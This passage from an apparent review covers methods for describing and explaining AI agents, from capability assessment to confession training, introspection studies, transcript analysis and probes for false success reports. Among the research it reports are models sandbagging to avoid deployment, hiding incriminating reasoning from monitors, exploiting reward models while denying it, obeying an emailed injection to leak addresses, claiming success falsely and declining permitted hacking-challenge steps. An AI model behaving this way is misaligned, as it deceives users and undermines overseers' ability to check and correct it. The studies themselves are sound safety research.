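These experiments measured the number of tests and the time taken. Verma and colleagues rely on their theorems for accuracy, so the experiments don't show how accurate the descriptions would be if an assumption failed. The software also built its list of candidates from the agent's solution to one random game at each grid size, whereas the fourth theorem assumes unlimited traces. A separate study with 108 people found that the capability descriptions helped them predict the outcome of the agent's behaviour better than descriptions of the keys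 did.

### Agents that change

A description goes out of date when the agent changes. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents DAAISy, a program that updates the description. It starts with the old description and a short recording of the updated agent, and tests only the details that seem to have changed. Like agent interrogation, it describes actions with known names and assumes determinism and full observability.

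In one example, a rover could collect rock samples whenever its battery was at least half full. After an update, it needs a full battery. Mission planners who don't know this will give it more work than it can do.

New abilities are easy to notice in a recording because the agent does something that the old description rules out. Lost abilities are harder to notice. For example, if an updated rover can no longer collect samples at half charge, the recording will contain only samples collected with a full battery, which the old description also allows.

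DAAISy looks for lost abilities by comparing plans, assuming that the agent takes the fewest possible steps. If the recorded rover recharges before taking a sample while the old description allows a shorter plan without recharging, the rover has probably lost an ability. DAAISy finds the first action where the two plans differ and tests every detail of that action. When the simulated rover has to take a sample with a half-full battery, it completes no steps, which confirms the change.

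The comparison is less useful for an agent that often takes detours. Each detour would look like a lost ability and lead to extra tests, which would then show that nothing had changed.

Nayyar and colleagues tested DAAISy in six planning domains, using a single recording of ten actions in each. When half the details of the rover domain had changed, DAAISy needed 61 tests on average, while agent interrogation, starting from scratch, needed 316 to reach the same accuracy. In the smallest domain, DAAISy needed 6.5 and agent interrogation needed 15.

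DAAISy runs fewer tests because it skips details that the recording gives no reason to doubt, so it can miss changes. When more than half of the details had changed, its descriptions were at least 70% accurate in five of the six domains, while agent interrogation always reached full accuracy eventually. DAAISy is therefore a reasonable choice after a small update, but the researchers do not settle how large a change would justify starting again. Missed changes are most dangerous when the agent has lost an ability that somebody still relies on, and a recording is least likely to reveal those changes.

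### Outcomes that depend on chance

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) drops the assumption of determinism. But its method, QACE, requires the agent's developer to supply the names of the agent's capabilities, so it describes capabilities without discovering them.

One of the test agents is a robot that works in a café. A user can tell it to pick up an item, and the finished description of that action lists its conditions and possible outcomes. The robot's arm must be empty, and the robot must have charge and be in the same place as the item. It then has a 70% chance of holding the item, a 20% chance of losing its charge without picking anything up, and a 10% chance of achieving nothing.

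A fixed sequence of steps is a poor test for such a robot, because one failed pick-up would make the remaining steps pointless. QACE therefore uses policies as tests. For example, the robot picks up an item if its arm is empty, drives to the dishwasher if it is holding the item, and puts the item in once it is there. The simulator runs each policy several times (five in the experiments). QACE first uses the same kind of distinguishing tests as before to determine which outcomes are possible. It then estimates each outcome's probability from how often it occurred.

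The researchers prove that if the vocabulary covers everything in the agent's true model, the description contains every possible outcome and no impossible ones. If the vocabulary covers only part of the model, the description may omit some possible outcomes but still contains no impossible ones. The estimated probabilities converge to the true values as the number of runs grows, provided that QACE can distinguish the outcomes from at least one starting state. For example, if a switch sometimes turns on a light and sometimes does nothing, some tests must start with the light off, because the two outcomes look the same when the light is already on.

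To measure accuracy, the researchers compare the predicted and true probabilities of a set of test transitions D:

δ = (1/|D|) Σ |P_true(s′ | s, c) − P_learned(s′ | s, c)|.

Here each transition in D goes from state s to state s′ when the agent uses capability c. A perfect description has a distance δ of 0. The descriptions QACE learned had distances close to 0 for all five agents: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driving agent, a first responder and an elevator controller. QACE learned each agent's description from one small problem with at most seven objects, and the descriptions remained accurate on larger problems.

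The researchers also compared QACE with GLIB, a program that explores by setting itself distant goals. The café robot's software wasn't compatible with GLIB, so they compared the two on only the other four agents. QACE needed at most 4% as many samples to match the accuracy at which the better version of GLIB levelled off. GLIB was slightly better only for the warehouse robot, which has just two capabilities.

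### Discovering what language-model agents can do

A language-model agent accepts almost any request, so its developer can't supply a complete list of capability names. PCML, the method in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025), discovers the capabilities itself, as the 2022 algorithm does, but also models outcomes that depend on chance. Its descriptions can join conditions with "or" instead of only listing them. It still needs a simulator, full observability and a user vocabulary.

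In PCML, a capability consists of an *intent*, which is a result the agent can try to achieve, and rules for what can happen when it tries, including side effects. For example, a cleaning robot may have the intent of cleaning a room. Under one rule, if the robot has the vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at its charger, it has a 50% chance of cleaning the room and running out of charge, a 25% chance of cleaning the room and ending up at the charger, and a 25% chance of running out of charge with the room still dirty.

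PCML finds its first intents by taking random actions in the simulator and noting which properties change. It adds the same kinds of change for other objects of the same type, and gives the intents to the agent to see which it can achieve. As the tests go on, PCML groups the tested states by their outcomes. Let S₁, S₂ and so on be these groups for one capability. PCML keeps two versions of the condition for the outcomes of group Sᵢ:

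- The *pessimistic* condition holds in state s only if s ∈ Sᵢ, so it covers nothing that PCML hasn't tested.
- The *optimistic* condition holds in state s if s ∉ Sⱼ for every j ≠ i, so it also covers every untested state.

The two versions make different predictions wherever PCML lacks evidence. PCML therefore searches for a policy that leads the agent to states where these predictions differ most, and runs that policy 25 times. PCML stops after 20 tests in a row reveal nothing new, or when time runs out.

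Both versions include every outcome that PCML has observed, and the pessimistic version includes no others. Bramblett and colleagues prove that the description is correct, apart from the exact probabilities, if the two versions agree, PCML has sampled every possible effect, and the vocabulary can express the agent's true capabilities. The probabilities become more accurate with more samples. As with the 2022 algorithm, nobody can tell from the tests alone whether every possible effect has appeared.

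The researchers applied PCML to several kinds of agent, including a reinforcement-learning agent that cooks in a simulated kitchen and two language-model agents. GPT-4.1-mini controlled a character in a small grid with locked doors, a key and lava, and Llama-3.1-8B chose actions for a simulated robot that moves blocks. The table shows some findings for the two language-model agents and for a planner that stacks blocks.

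| Agent | Intent | What PCML found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Go to the north-west quarter of the grid | Succeeds 10% of the time, and also picks up a key and opens a door it doesn't need |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Get the blue key in the south-west quarter | Succeeds 80% of the time from the north-west quarter, but fails if it starts near the key |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Put the green block on the yellow one | Succeeds about 6% of the time, and picks up the whole tower 40% of the time |
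| Planner | Place block A | Puts it on block C if C is clear, otherwise on block B |

The failure near the key supports the group's original argument, because few users would think to ask whether an agent can pick up something right beside it. Developers can also use the finding for the block-moving robot to identify a cause. The robot's image-recognition software often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when the two are close together. Both language models are small and much weaker than current ones, so the results show what PCML can uncover but little about what today's agents can do.

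To measure accuracy, the researchers compared PCML with a version that chose its tests at random. The distance between PCML's descriptions and the agents' sampled behaviour was about 60% lower for GPT-4.1-mini and the kitchen agent. It was only about 20% lower for the block-moving robot, which behaved so erratically that even well-chosen tests revealed little. Runs could last up to 12 hours for GPT-4.1-mini and two days for the block-moving robot. Asking a language model directly what it can do would take seconds, but its answer would need checking.

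PCML's descriptions also generalise less than those of the 2022 algorithm. Bramblett and colleagues first tried replacing particular objects with placeholders, as in step 4 of that algorithm, but this made the descriptions inaccurate. For example, GPT-4.1-mini could pick up the key from some quarters of the grid but not from others with the same connections to their neighbours. One description for all these quarters would have been shorter and easier to remember, but wrong. PCML therefore describes each capability separately for each object.

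The final description is the pessimistic one, which is safer but covers only states that were tested. Its conditions can amount to a long list of individual states, which may not be easy to read even in the user's own words. The researchers evaluated the descriptions' accuracy but did not test whether people could use them.

The planner puts block A on C whenever C is clear because of how it breaks ties between equally good plans, but a user who reads about this pattern might conclude that the planner can't put A on B in that situation. Bramblett and colleagues consider it an open problem to distinguish such preferences from real limits. One partial remedy would be to give the planner the explicit intent of putting A on B while C is clear. That works for a choice that somebody has noticed, but an agent with many possible goals makes many choices that look like limits.

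## Letting a language-model agent answer for itself

Asking an agent is the most direct way to find out what it did, why it did it or what it can do. Users can ask a language-model agent any question in ordinary words, whereas users of the warehouse planner had to choose from seven forms of question. Nobody has to write a planning model, define a user vocabulary or build a simulator first. The agent already has the history of its task in its context, including its instructions, its tool calls and their results, and developers can train it to report on them honestly.

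There is also good evidence that such answers are informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make simple decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, such as a patient of a different age. They saw the original decision each time, but saw the explanation only half the time. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

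gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. However, the tests used single decisions about short descriptions, and an agent's task may involve hundreds of steps.

### Where the answer comes from

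A language model writes text one small piece at a time. It computes each piece from its *context*, all the text it can currently read, and produces large arrays of internal numbers, called *activations*, along the way. If a user asks "Why did you do that?", the model continues writing from a context that now ends with the question, instead of looking up a stored reason as SHRDLU did.

When the model answers, it can draw on the text in its context and, through attention, on its activations from earlier in the task. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this could let a model report reasoning it never wrote down. But the model doesn't have to use those activations, and it can often infer a sensible reason from the text alone, as an outsider reading the same transcript could. A language model playing Link could say that getting the key first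 saves four keystrokes, whether it compared the routes before it moved or only after the user asked.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) shows how an answer can mix the two sources. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, then replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. He then repeated the test while adding the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the original sentence, and the model more often accepted the word as its own. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations.

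The model's claim to have meant the word "bread" depended on its earlier activations, but the model also made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind, when the real cause was Lindsey's intervention.

An agent's explanations also depend on chance, because models usually pick each piece of text partly at random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can explain the same input differently on different runs, and argues that one run is not enough to judge whether the model's explanations are faithful.

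### Before, during and after the action

Agents report on themselves at several points in a task, and the timing affects what a report can reveal.

| Self-report | When the agent writes it | Relation to the action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before acting | Can guide the action, but the agent may depart from it |
| Chain of thought | While deciding | Can shape the decision, but may leave out what mattered |
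| Final report | After the task | Cannot affect the actions it describes |
| Answer to a later question | When someone asks | Depends on how much of the history is still in the context |

A plan gives the user a chance to object before the agent acts, but it can only cover what the agent foresees. For example, a coding agent that plans to fix a bug may discover halfway through that it also has to change a database. A later section discusses how well people use the chance to object.

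The chain of thought has the closest connection to the action, because it is part of the context from which the model computes its next steps. Yuan, Lin and colleagues point out in *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) that an agent may also save its reasoning to memory, so an unsupported assumption can affect many later actions. Their software checks each reasoning step against the available evidence and repairs faulty steps before the agent acts. This makes the reasoning sounder, but a well-supported step may still have played no part in the agent's choice of action.

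A model can also learn to control what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra does this better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI found this mainly in tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, but concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

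An agent can describe finished work in its final report and in answers to later questions, which can cover things the report left out. But if the software has shortened the history or started a new session, the agent no longer has the full text or the associated activations, and can answer only from the notes that remain.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to admit when they broke instructions or took shortcuts. The researchers applied it to a version of GPT-5 Thinking, as follows:

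1. The model answers the user and receives the usual reward for qualities such as correctness, style and safety.
2. A system message then asks for a *confession*, a separate report on that answer.
3. The model lists all the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, by checking whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered.
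5. This score affects only the training of the confession. It never changes the reward for the main answer.

A model that cheats on a programming test therefore keeps whatever reward the cheating earned, and gets a further reward for admitting it.

The reward model has no answer key, so it can be wrong. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty should still earn more reward, because telling the truth is easier than constructing a convincing lie. Suppose an honest attempt at a difficult task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and cheating has a 50% chance. Training will then favour cheating. Denying it afterwards might also work half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated. If the reward model accepts this evidence more than half the time, confessing will earn more reward on average than denying.

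The researchers tested this by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. One user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the first sentence, labelled 12, had 11 words. During training, the judge became worse at spotting wrong counts in the main answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

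The argument is weaker when a confession reports no faults. A judge can quickly check a fault that the model points out, but to confirm that there are none, it must search the whole answer, which is as hard as grading it. A model that learned which faults the judge overlooks could leave those out without being penalized.

### Missed and false confessions

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that were unlike those in its training and were designed to provoke scheming, cheating, broken instructions and made-up facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all its answers. The share of violations it failed to confess could be much higher. If it had broken instructions in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

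In a false confession, the model followed its instructions but reports that it didn't. The announcement gives no average rate of false confessions. Barak and colleagues report that when the bad behaviour under test had not occurred, the model usually denied it or didn't mention it, even before confession training.

Training made more difference when the bad behaviour had occurred. Mainly, the model more often reported a definite failure where it had previously said it was unsure. This is an improvement, but it may reflect more thorough checking rather than greater honesty. The tests tempted the model to misbehave but didn't necessarily give it a reason to lie about it afterwards.

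Results on one test got worse after training. In that test, the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it deliberately gave wrong answers. In most of the missed cases, it admitted that the answers were wrong but didn't say it had been trying to stay under the limit, so a user who wanted to know why the agent failed would not learn the most important fact.

According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Suppose a user tells a coding agent not to touch the tests, and the agent edits a file of expected test results. If it doesn't consider that file part of the tests, it can honestly report that it followed the instruction.

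The format also limits the questions a confession can answer, because it covers whether the model followed its instructions, not why it made a choice. Barak and colleagues gave confessions to monitors that had to detect whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, these monitors did worse than ones that read the chain of thought, although adding a confession sometimes helped. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may confess honestly about the things people ask about but not about the things they never thought to ask.

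### Interrogating an agent about its objectives

An agent may also have instructions to keep something from the user. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer questions about such secrets truthfully, using examples that had nothing to do with secrets. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and used each in two examples, one with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer. In each example, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

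The researchers tested the model on four long tasks in which it had a hidden objective as well as the user's. While organising a day trip, for example, it had to share the user's location with an outside email address indefinitely. The hidden objective was in the system prompt, along with strict instructions to keep it confidential. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had goals beyond helping the user.

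They summarised the results with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of admissions that were true, and recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted to. The original model always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98 and admitted to non-existent objectives at most 1% of the time. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. The trained model still confessed when the researchers gave it an innocent cover story. Asking whether its behaviour could cause harm worked less well than asking about hidden objectives.

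This is impressive for 770 short examples. But the hidden objective was written in the model's context, so the model only had to disclose text it could read. It also admitted to objectives it had failed to achieve, so its answers were evidence of its instructions, not of its actions. Another drawback is that the training teaches the model to give wrong answers on purpose so that it has something to admit.

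*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest persona in an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights. The adapter is switched off while the model does its main work, so the training doesn't change how the model does that work. Confession training and the training by Li, Phuong and Tan change the model's own weights, so they could affect the model's work as well as its reports.

### Reporting what training taught

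Training may also make an agent behave in ways that nothing in its context reveals. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of one model and taught each a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter on many of these copies so that each would describe its own behaviour when asked. They could then attach the adapter to new copies with behaviours that were not in its training.

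They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to behave in troubling ways and to deny it. An auditing agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool.

Another model had learned 52 behaviours that exploit flaws in a reward model. It reported only two of them when the researchers asked it directly, and 16 with the adapter. It never reported the objective behind all of them, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

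Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that these adapters missed some behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own adapter detected all seven behaviours they tested and roughly halved the rate of invented behaviours, but it requires access to the data used to train the model, which an ordinary user won't have.

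### Noticing a planted thought

None of these methods shows that a model examines its own activations when it answers. To test whether it does, Lindsey planted a thought in a model. He recorded the activations for a word, such as "dust", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations during a new conversation. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

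With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected word about 20% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't infer the injection from having already used the word.

Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and *grounded*, meaning that it would change if the internal state were different. A model that correctly calls itself a neural network may only be repeating its training. The model's report of the injected word meets this test, but the rest of its description may not. When it adds that the thought feels like an intrusion, nobody can tell whether that describes anything inside it.

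The ability also depends on the prompt. When the prompt didn't mention injections and only asked about unusual experiences, 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed something. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that an injection raised the probability that a smaller, open model would answer "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, but better prompts made the effect much larger.

Models may detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how the open model Gemma 3 27B detects injected thoughts. Some parts of the network respond to the injected thought and suppress other parts that would produce a default "no". When the researchers removed the activation pattern associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that training a model to refuse requests also teaches it to deny having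 thoughts.

### Reporting the causes of a choice

A user who asks "why?" wants to know what influenced a particular choice, which a planted word can't show. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this by giving GPT-4o preferences that it couldn't have guessed. They invented 100 shoppers, such as a Macbeth looking for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. A shopper chose the option with the highest score

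Σᵢ wᵢoᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value for it. The model learned from 50 choices per shopper but never saw the weights.

The researchers then estimated the weights behind the model's new choices and asked it, in separate conversations, how heavily it weighed each attribute. Its reports correlated at 0.54 with the estimated weights, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-4o without this training scored only 0.10, so common sense can't explain the result. Training the model to report the weights of some shoppers raised the correlation for the others to 0.74. It also raised the correlation for preferences the researchers hadn't instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71.

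Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the model was introspecting. Learning to choose tall ceilings may also have taught it to say it prefers them, without any connection between what it says and how it makes each choice.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the model's actual computations to determine the correct explanations. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint at the end, such as "Hint: A", and ran each question again without it. If the answer changed, the hint had affected it. Love and colleagues ran the same kind of test on behaviour trees, but Li, Guo and colleagues trained a model to predict the result instead of running the test.

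The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change. This table shows how often each model correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would be:

| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself | 83.4% |
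| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain Qwen3-8B | 58.1% |

Training can therefore make self-reports much more faithful, at least for one simple kind of influence. However, the trained model's reports described the model as it was before this training changed its weights.

### Access and incentive

The case for asking the agent depends on *privileged access*, meaning that the agent can draw on information about its own workings that an outsider with the same transcript lacks. Without this access, a different model could read the log and answer the user's questions just as well.

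The 25-point gap between the two trained models in the hint experiment is evidence for such access. Mayne and colleagues found a smaller advantage in models without special training. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had made the same decision. The original explanations gave gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, even when the other model was stronger. Another model's explanation would thus have provided most of the benefit.

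Other results suggest that even this advantage comes from similarity between models. When Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe what particular activation patterns in Llama-3.1-8B represent, the slightly older Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues found that models predict similar models better, but have no further advantage in predicting themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues also found that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. It concludes that the evidence for privileged access is mixed.

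An advantage from similarity is still useful, since no model resembles an agent more closely than the agent itself. Knowing how models of this kind tend to choose may be enough to predict the agent's next decision, but an engineer investigating why it deleted a file needs to know what caused that particular choice.

Access is also of little use if the agent has no incentive to report what it finds. The model with 52 learned behaviours could describe at least 16 of them but admitted to two. Confession training provides this incentive when a judge can check the report, such as whether the agent edited a test file. Checking why the agent edited the file is much harder, because the judge would need evidence such as a second run with the supposed reason removed. Without such evidence, training may reward a plausible but false reason as much as the true one.

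## Answering from the agent's records and internal states

The opposing view is that nobody can guarantee an agent's account of itself is accurate. The agent's reply to a question is new text, written for the person who asked. A safer answer would use evidence that existed before the question: the commands the agent ran, their results, and the activations the model computed along the way. For example, if a coding agent reports that all the tests passed, the user can read the test program's output instead of relying on the report.

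### What a complete record contains

According to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), an agent's log can include the text the model received, the text it wrote (including tool calls and any chain of thought), whatever the tools returned, and metadata such as times and error codes. Anyone interpreting the log also needs to know the set-up, such as which tools the agent had and how many steps it could take.

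Small omissions from an agent's log can hide something important. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. A log without the error messages would have hidden the leak.

Text isn't enough if the agent works from screenshots. *MMPact* (2026) presents a method for shortening such agents' histories, along with a set of questions about 108 recorded computer tasks. To identify the questions that depended on the images, it had a model answer each one five times with the screenshots and five times without.

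Who supplied each entry also matters. According to Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, the documentation for a commercial agent platform, the platform's transcripts name the user behind each request, but the agent supplies that name and nothing checks it. The chain of thought may be unreliable too, because a model can learn to control what it reveals there.

A complete record shows what the agent did, in what order and with what result, but often not why. For example, the two agents that play Link leave identical records of the corridor game.

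### Asking questions about transcripts

Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts Docent* points out that a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Few users will read that much, but another language model can. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving a model the transcript and asking what happened or where the agent first went wrong. They recommend this for forming hypotheses, which then need systematic checks.

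To check a hypothesis about why an agent failed, someone has to decide what signs to look for in its transcripts. Dubois and colleagues describe a set of 40 hacking challenges on which scores were unexpectedly low. In some transcripts, the agent had declined important steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed others that were worded differently, so the researchers needed a more sophisticated method. Language models can recognise varied wording, but they spot explicit signs better than subtle ones, and people still have to validate their judgements.

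Docent, a tool from the AI research organisation Transluce, organises this work for teams that evaluate agents. The user asks a question in ordinary language, and a coding agent writes a program to answer it. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes the program's two kinds of step. Query steps select, group and count data with database commands. Reading steps give selected material to a language model with a written instruction. To find an agent's most common mistakes, for example, the program might:

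1. select 100 transcripts;
2. have a model summarise the mistakes in each one;
3. collect the summaries;
4. have a model sort them into five to ten categories.

The user can inspect every query, instruction and result. A reading step can also require the model to cite the passages that support its answer, so the user can check them in the transcript.

A citation lets the user check an answer, but the answer can still be wrong because the model may have misread the passage. Transluce's *Docent Agent* adds that a step can cite only the material it received directly. In the example above, the last step can cite the summaries but not the transcripts, so the user has to go back through the program's earlier steps to find the original evidence.

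Transluce also warns that models are more likely to invent an answer when the transcripts don't contain one. A model asked to compare two runs will probably report a difference whether or not there is one. Transluce therefore advises users to have the model assess each run separately and to do the comparison themselves.

An investigation using Docent looked at why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks. According to a summary on the 3Blue1Brown website, the newer model ran out of time in 49% of cases and the older one in 29%. The logs show the time-outs, but the tasks would have to be run again to find out how many the newer model would have solved with more time.

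### From relevant passages to influential ones

A cited passage can be relevant to an action without having influenced it, or have influenced it without being relevant. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) studies an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and finds that a document's apparent usefulness doesn't predict its causal usefulness. The agent writes each new search after reading the previous results, so a paragraph that doesn't contain the answer can still lead to the search that finds it.

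Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, measure influence directly, using the probability that the model assigns to its own action. They first divide the history into entries C₁, C₂ and so on, such as a user's message, a thought or a tool result. They then show the model the history one entry at a time and calculate how likely it would be to take action a at each point:

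ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ).

The influence of entry i is the gain gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁. Suppose an assistant's probability of sending someone's address to a stranger is 0.001 before it reads an email and 0.1 afterwards. The email's gain is log 0.1 − log 0.001, or about 4.6.

The second stage looks for the sentences responsible within the most influential entries. Let H be the history up to and including the entry. Each sentence s receives two scores:

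Drop(s) = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | H).

Drop is high if the action becomes less likely without the sentence, and Hold is high if the sentence is enough by itself to make the action likely. When the method adds them, log p(a | H) cancels out:

Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | H without s).

The final score therefore compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence.

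Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight trajectories from Llama-3.1-70B. In one, the assistant obeyed an emailed command to ignore its instructions and send private address data to an outsider. The method identified the email as the decisive entry and the command as the decisive sentence. In another, the agent was supposed to favour extreme frugality but recommended a $1,000 chair. The most influential sentence came from the user's earlier remark that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800.

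Attribution can also contradict an agent's self-report. One agent failed to find a report online, claimed to have found "alternative sources", and wrote a training manual. The log shows that its searches failed. The strongest influence in the attribution was the user's request, which had described the missing report in detail, suggesting that the manual's content came from there.

To measure the method's accuracy, the researchers asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and kept those that all five chose. The method's top sentence was among them 94% of the time, compared with 81% when the researchers used only the effect of removing a sentence. These figures fit 15 and 13 hits out of 16, which would be a difference of only two. The test also measures agreement with what people find plausible, which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish from faithfulness.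 If the method picked a sentence that influenced the model in a way nobody expected, that would count as an error.

The agent's own words sometimes get the highest score. In a delivery example, the user reported a rainstorm and the agent moved the package to the garage. The most influential entry was the memory update the agent made after the report, which recorded heavy rain and high risk. That update did influence the decision, but a user who wants to know what started the change has to go back one more step, to the user's report.

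Users also can't assess the agent's reason from an influence score alone, because the score doesn't show how the agent used the sentence. The sentence about the $800 made the recommendation more likely. The agent may have inferred that good equipment pays for itself, which the user could dispute, or it may have responded only to the word "expensive" next to a happy outcome. The method also measures support for a single action. To answer "why the chair rather than a cheaper one?", one would have to calculate how much each sentence favoured one recommendation over the other, which Qian and colleagues didn't test.

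### Detecting reports that claim too much

Often the user's first question is simply whether the agent did the work. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, try to detect false reports of success from the model's activations. They define such reports with two yes-or-no judgements. For an instruction x, a trajectory τ and a final report R:

- φ_exec(x, τ) is 1 if the trajectory supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and 0 otherwise.
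- φ_report(x, R) is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies that the agent completed it, and 0 otherwise.

A report is unfaithful in this sense if φ_exec < φ_report. An agent that can't open a required file and searches the web instead still reports faithfully if it discloses the substitution. The definition doesn't depend on whether the agent meant to deceive.

Xu and colleagues collected 3,210 episodes from three small open models. Some tasks came from an earlier benchmark of agents that hide failure, and others were new tasks that the agents could complete. In the impossible tasks, a tool didn't work or the necessary source was missing or useless, so the researchers knew that the agent had failed and only had to judge its report. They found 940 false reports of success and 839 honest reports of failure. In the other 1,431 episodes, the agent succeeded.

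The detector is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. At every step, the software records the activations at the last token of the model's input, before the model writes anything. It then joins three sets of activations into one long list z: those from the first step, a weighted average from the two or three steps before the report, and those from the report step. The estimated risk is

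p = σ(w·z + b),

where w and b are learned and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. To monitor an agent while it works, the software uses the current step in place of the report step.

The researchers compared the probe with two language models acting as judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which read the report and up to the whole trajectory. Averaged over the three agents, the probe's F1 score was 0.79, which was 0.059 above the best judge's. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random unfaithful episode higher than a random faithful one, was 0.92, which was 0.086 above the best judge's. Today's models are much more capable than either judge, so a current one might do as well as the probe. The probe would still be much faster, since it takes less than 0.2 milliseconds per step.

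The mix of tasks also makes the results look better than they are. The probe's AUC partly reflects easy comparisons with episodes in which nothing went wrong. A detector that only recognised the impossible tasks and flagged them all would have an F1 score of about 0.69, because 940 of those 1,779 episodes were unfaithful. The probe scores higher than that, so it seems to detect more than whether a task is impossible, but about a quarter of its alarms were false.

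A risk score also comes without an explanation. In one episode, an agent had to download and summarise the proceedings of a physics conference. It saved an error message in place of the document, wrote a summary anyway, and reported that the work was complete. The probe gave a risk of 0.9999, but a user would have to read the error message in the saved file to learn what went wrong. In another episode, the agent had to find the last ingredient of a recipe in a presentation that contained only random text. It answered "Philosopher's Stone", yet the probe gave a risk of 0.0004.

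### Asking the agent to check its work

MCAIR also uses the probe to trigger a self-review. When the risk exceeds 0.5, the software interrupts the agent and prompts it to check which evidence it actually obtained. Before the user receives the final report, the software can prompt the agent to check again and correct the report. The researchers tested this with three system prompts: one with an instruction not to give up, one without it, and one with an instruction to report limitations honestly. The table gives the share of reports that falsely claimed success.

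| Agent | System prompt | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | Don't give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | Be honest | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Don't give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
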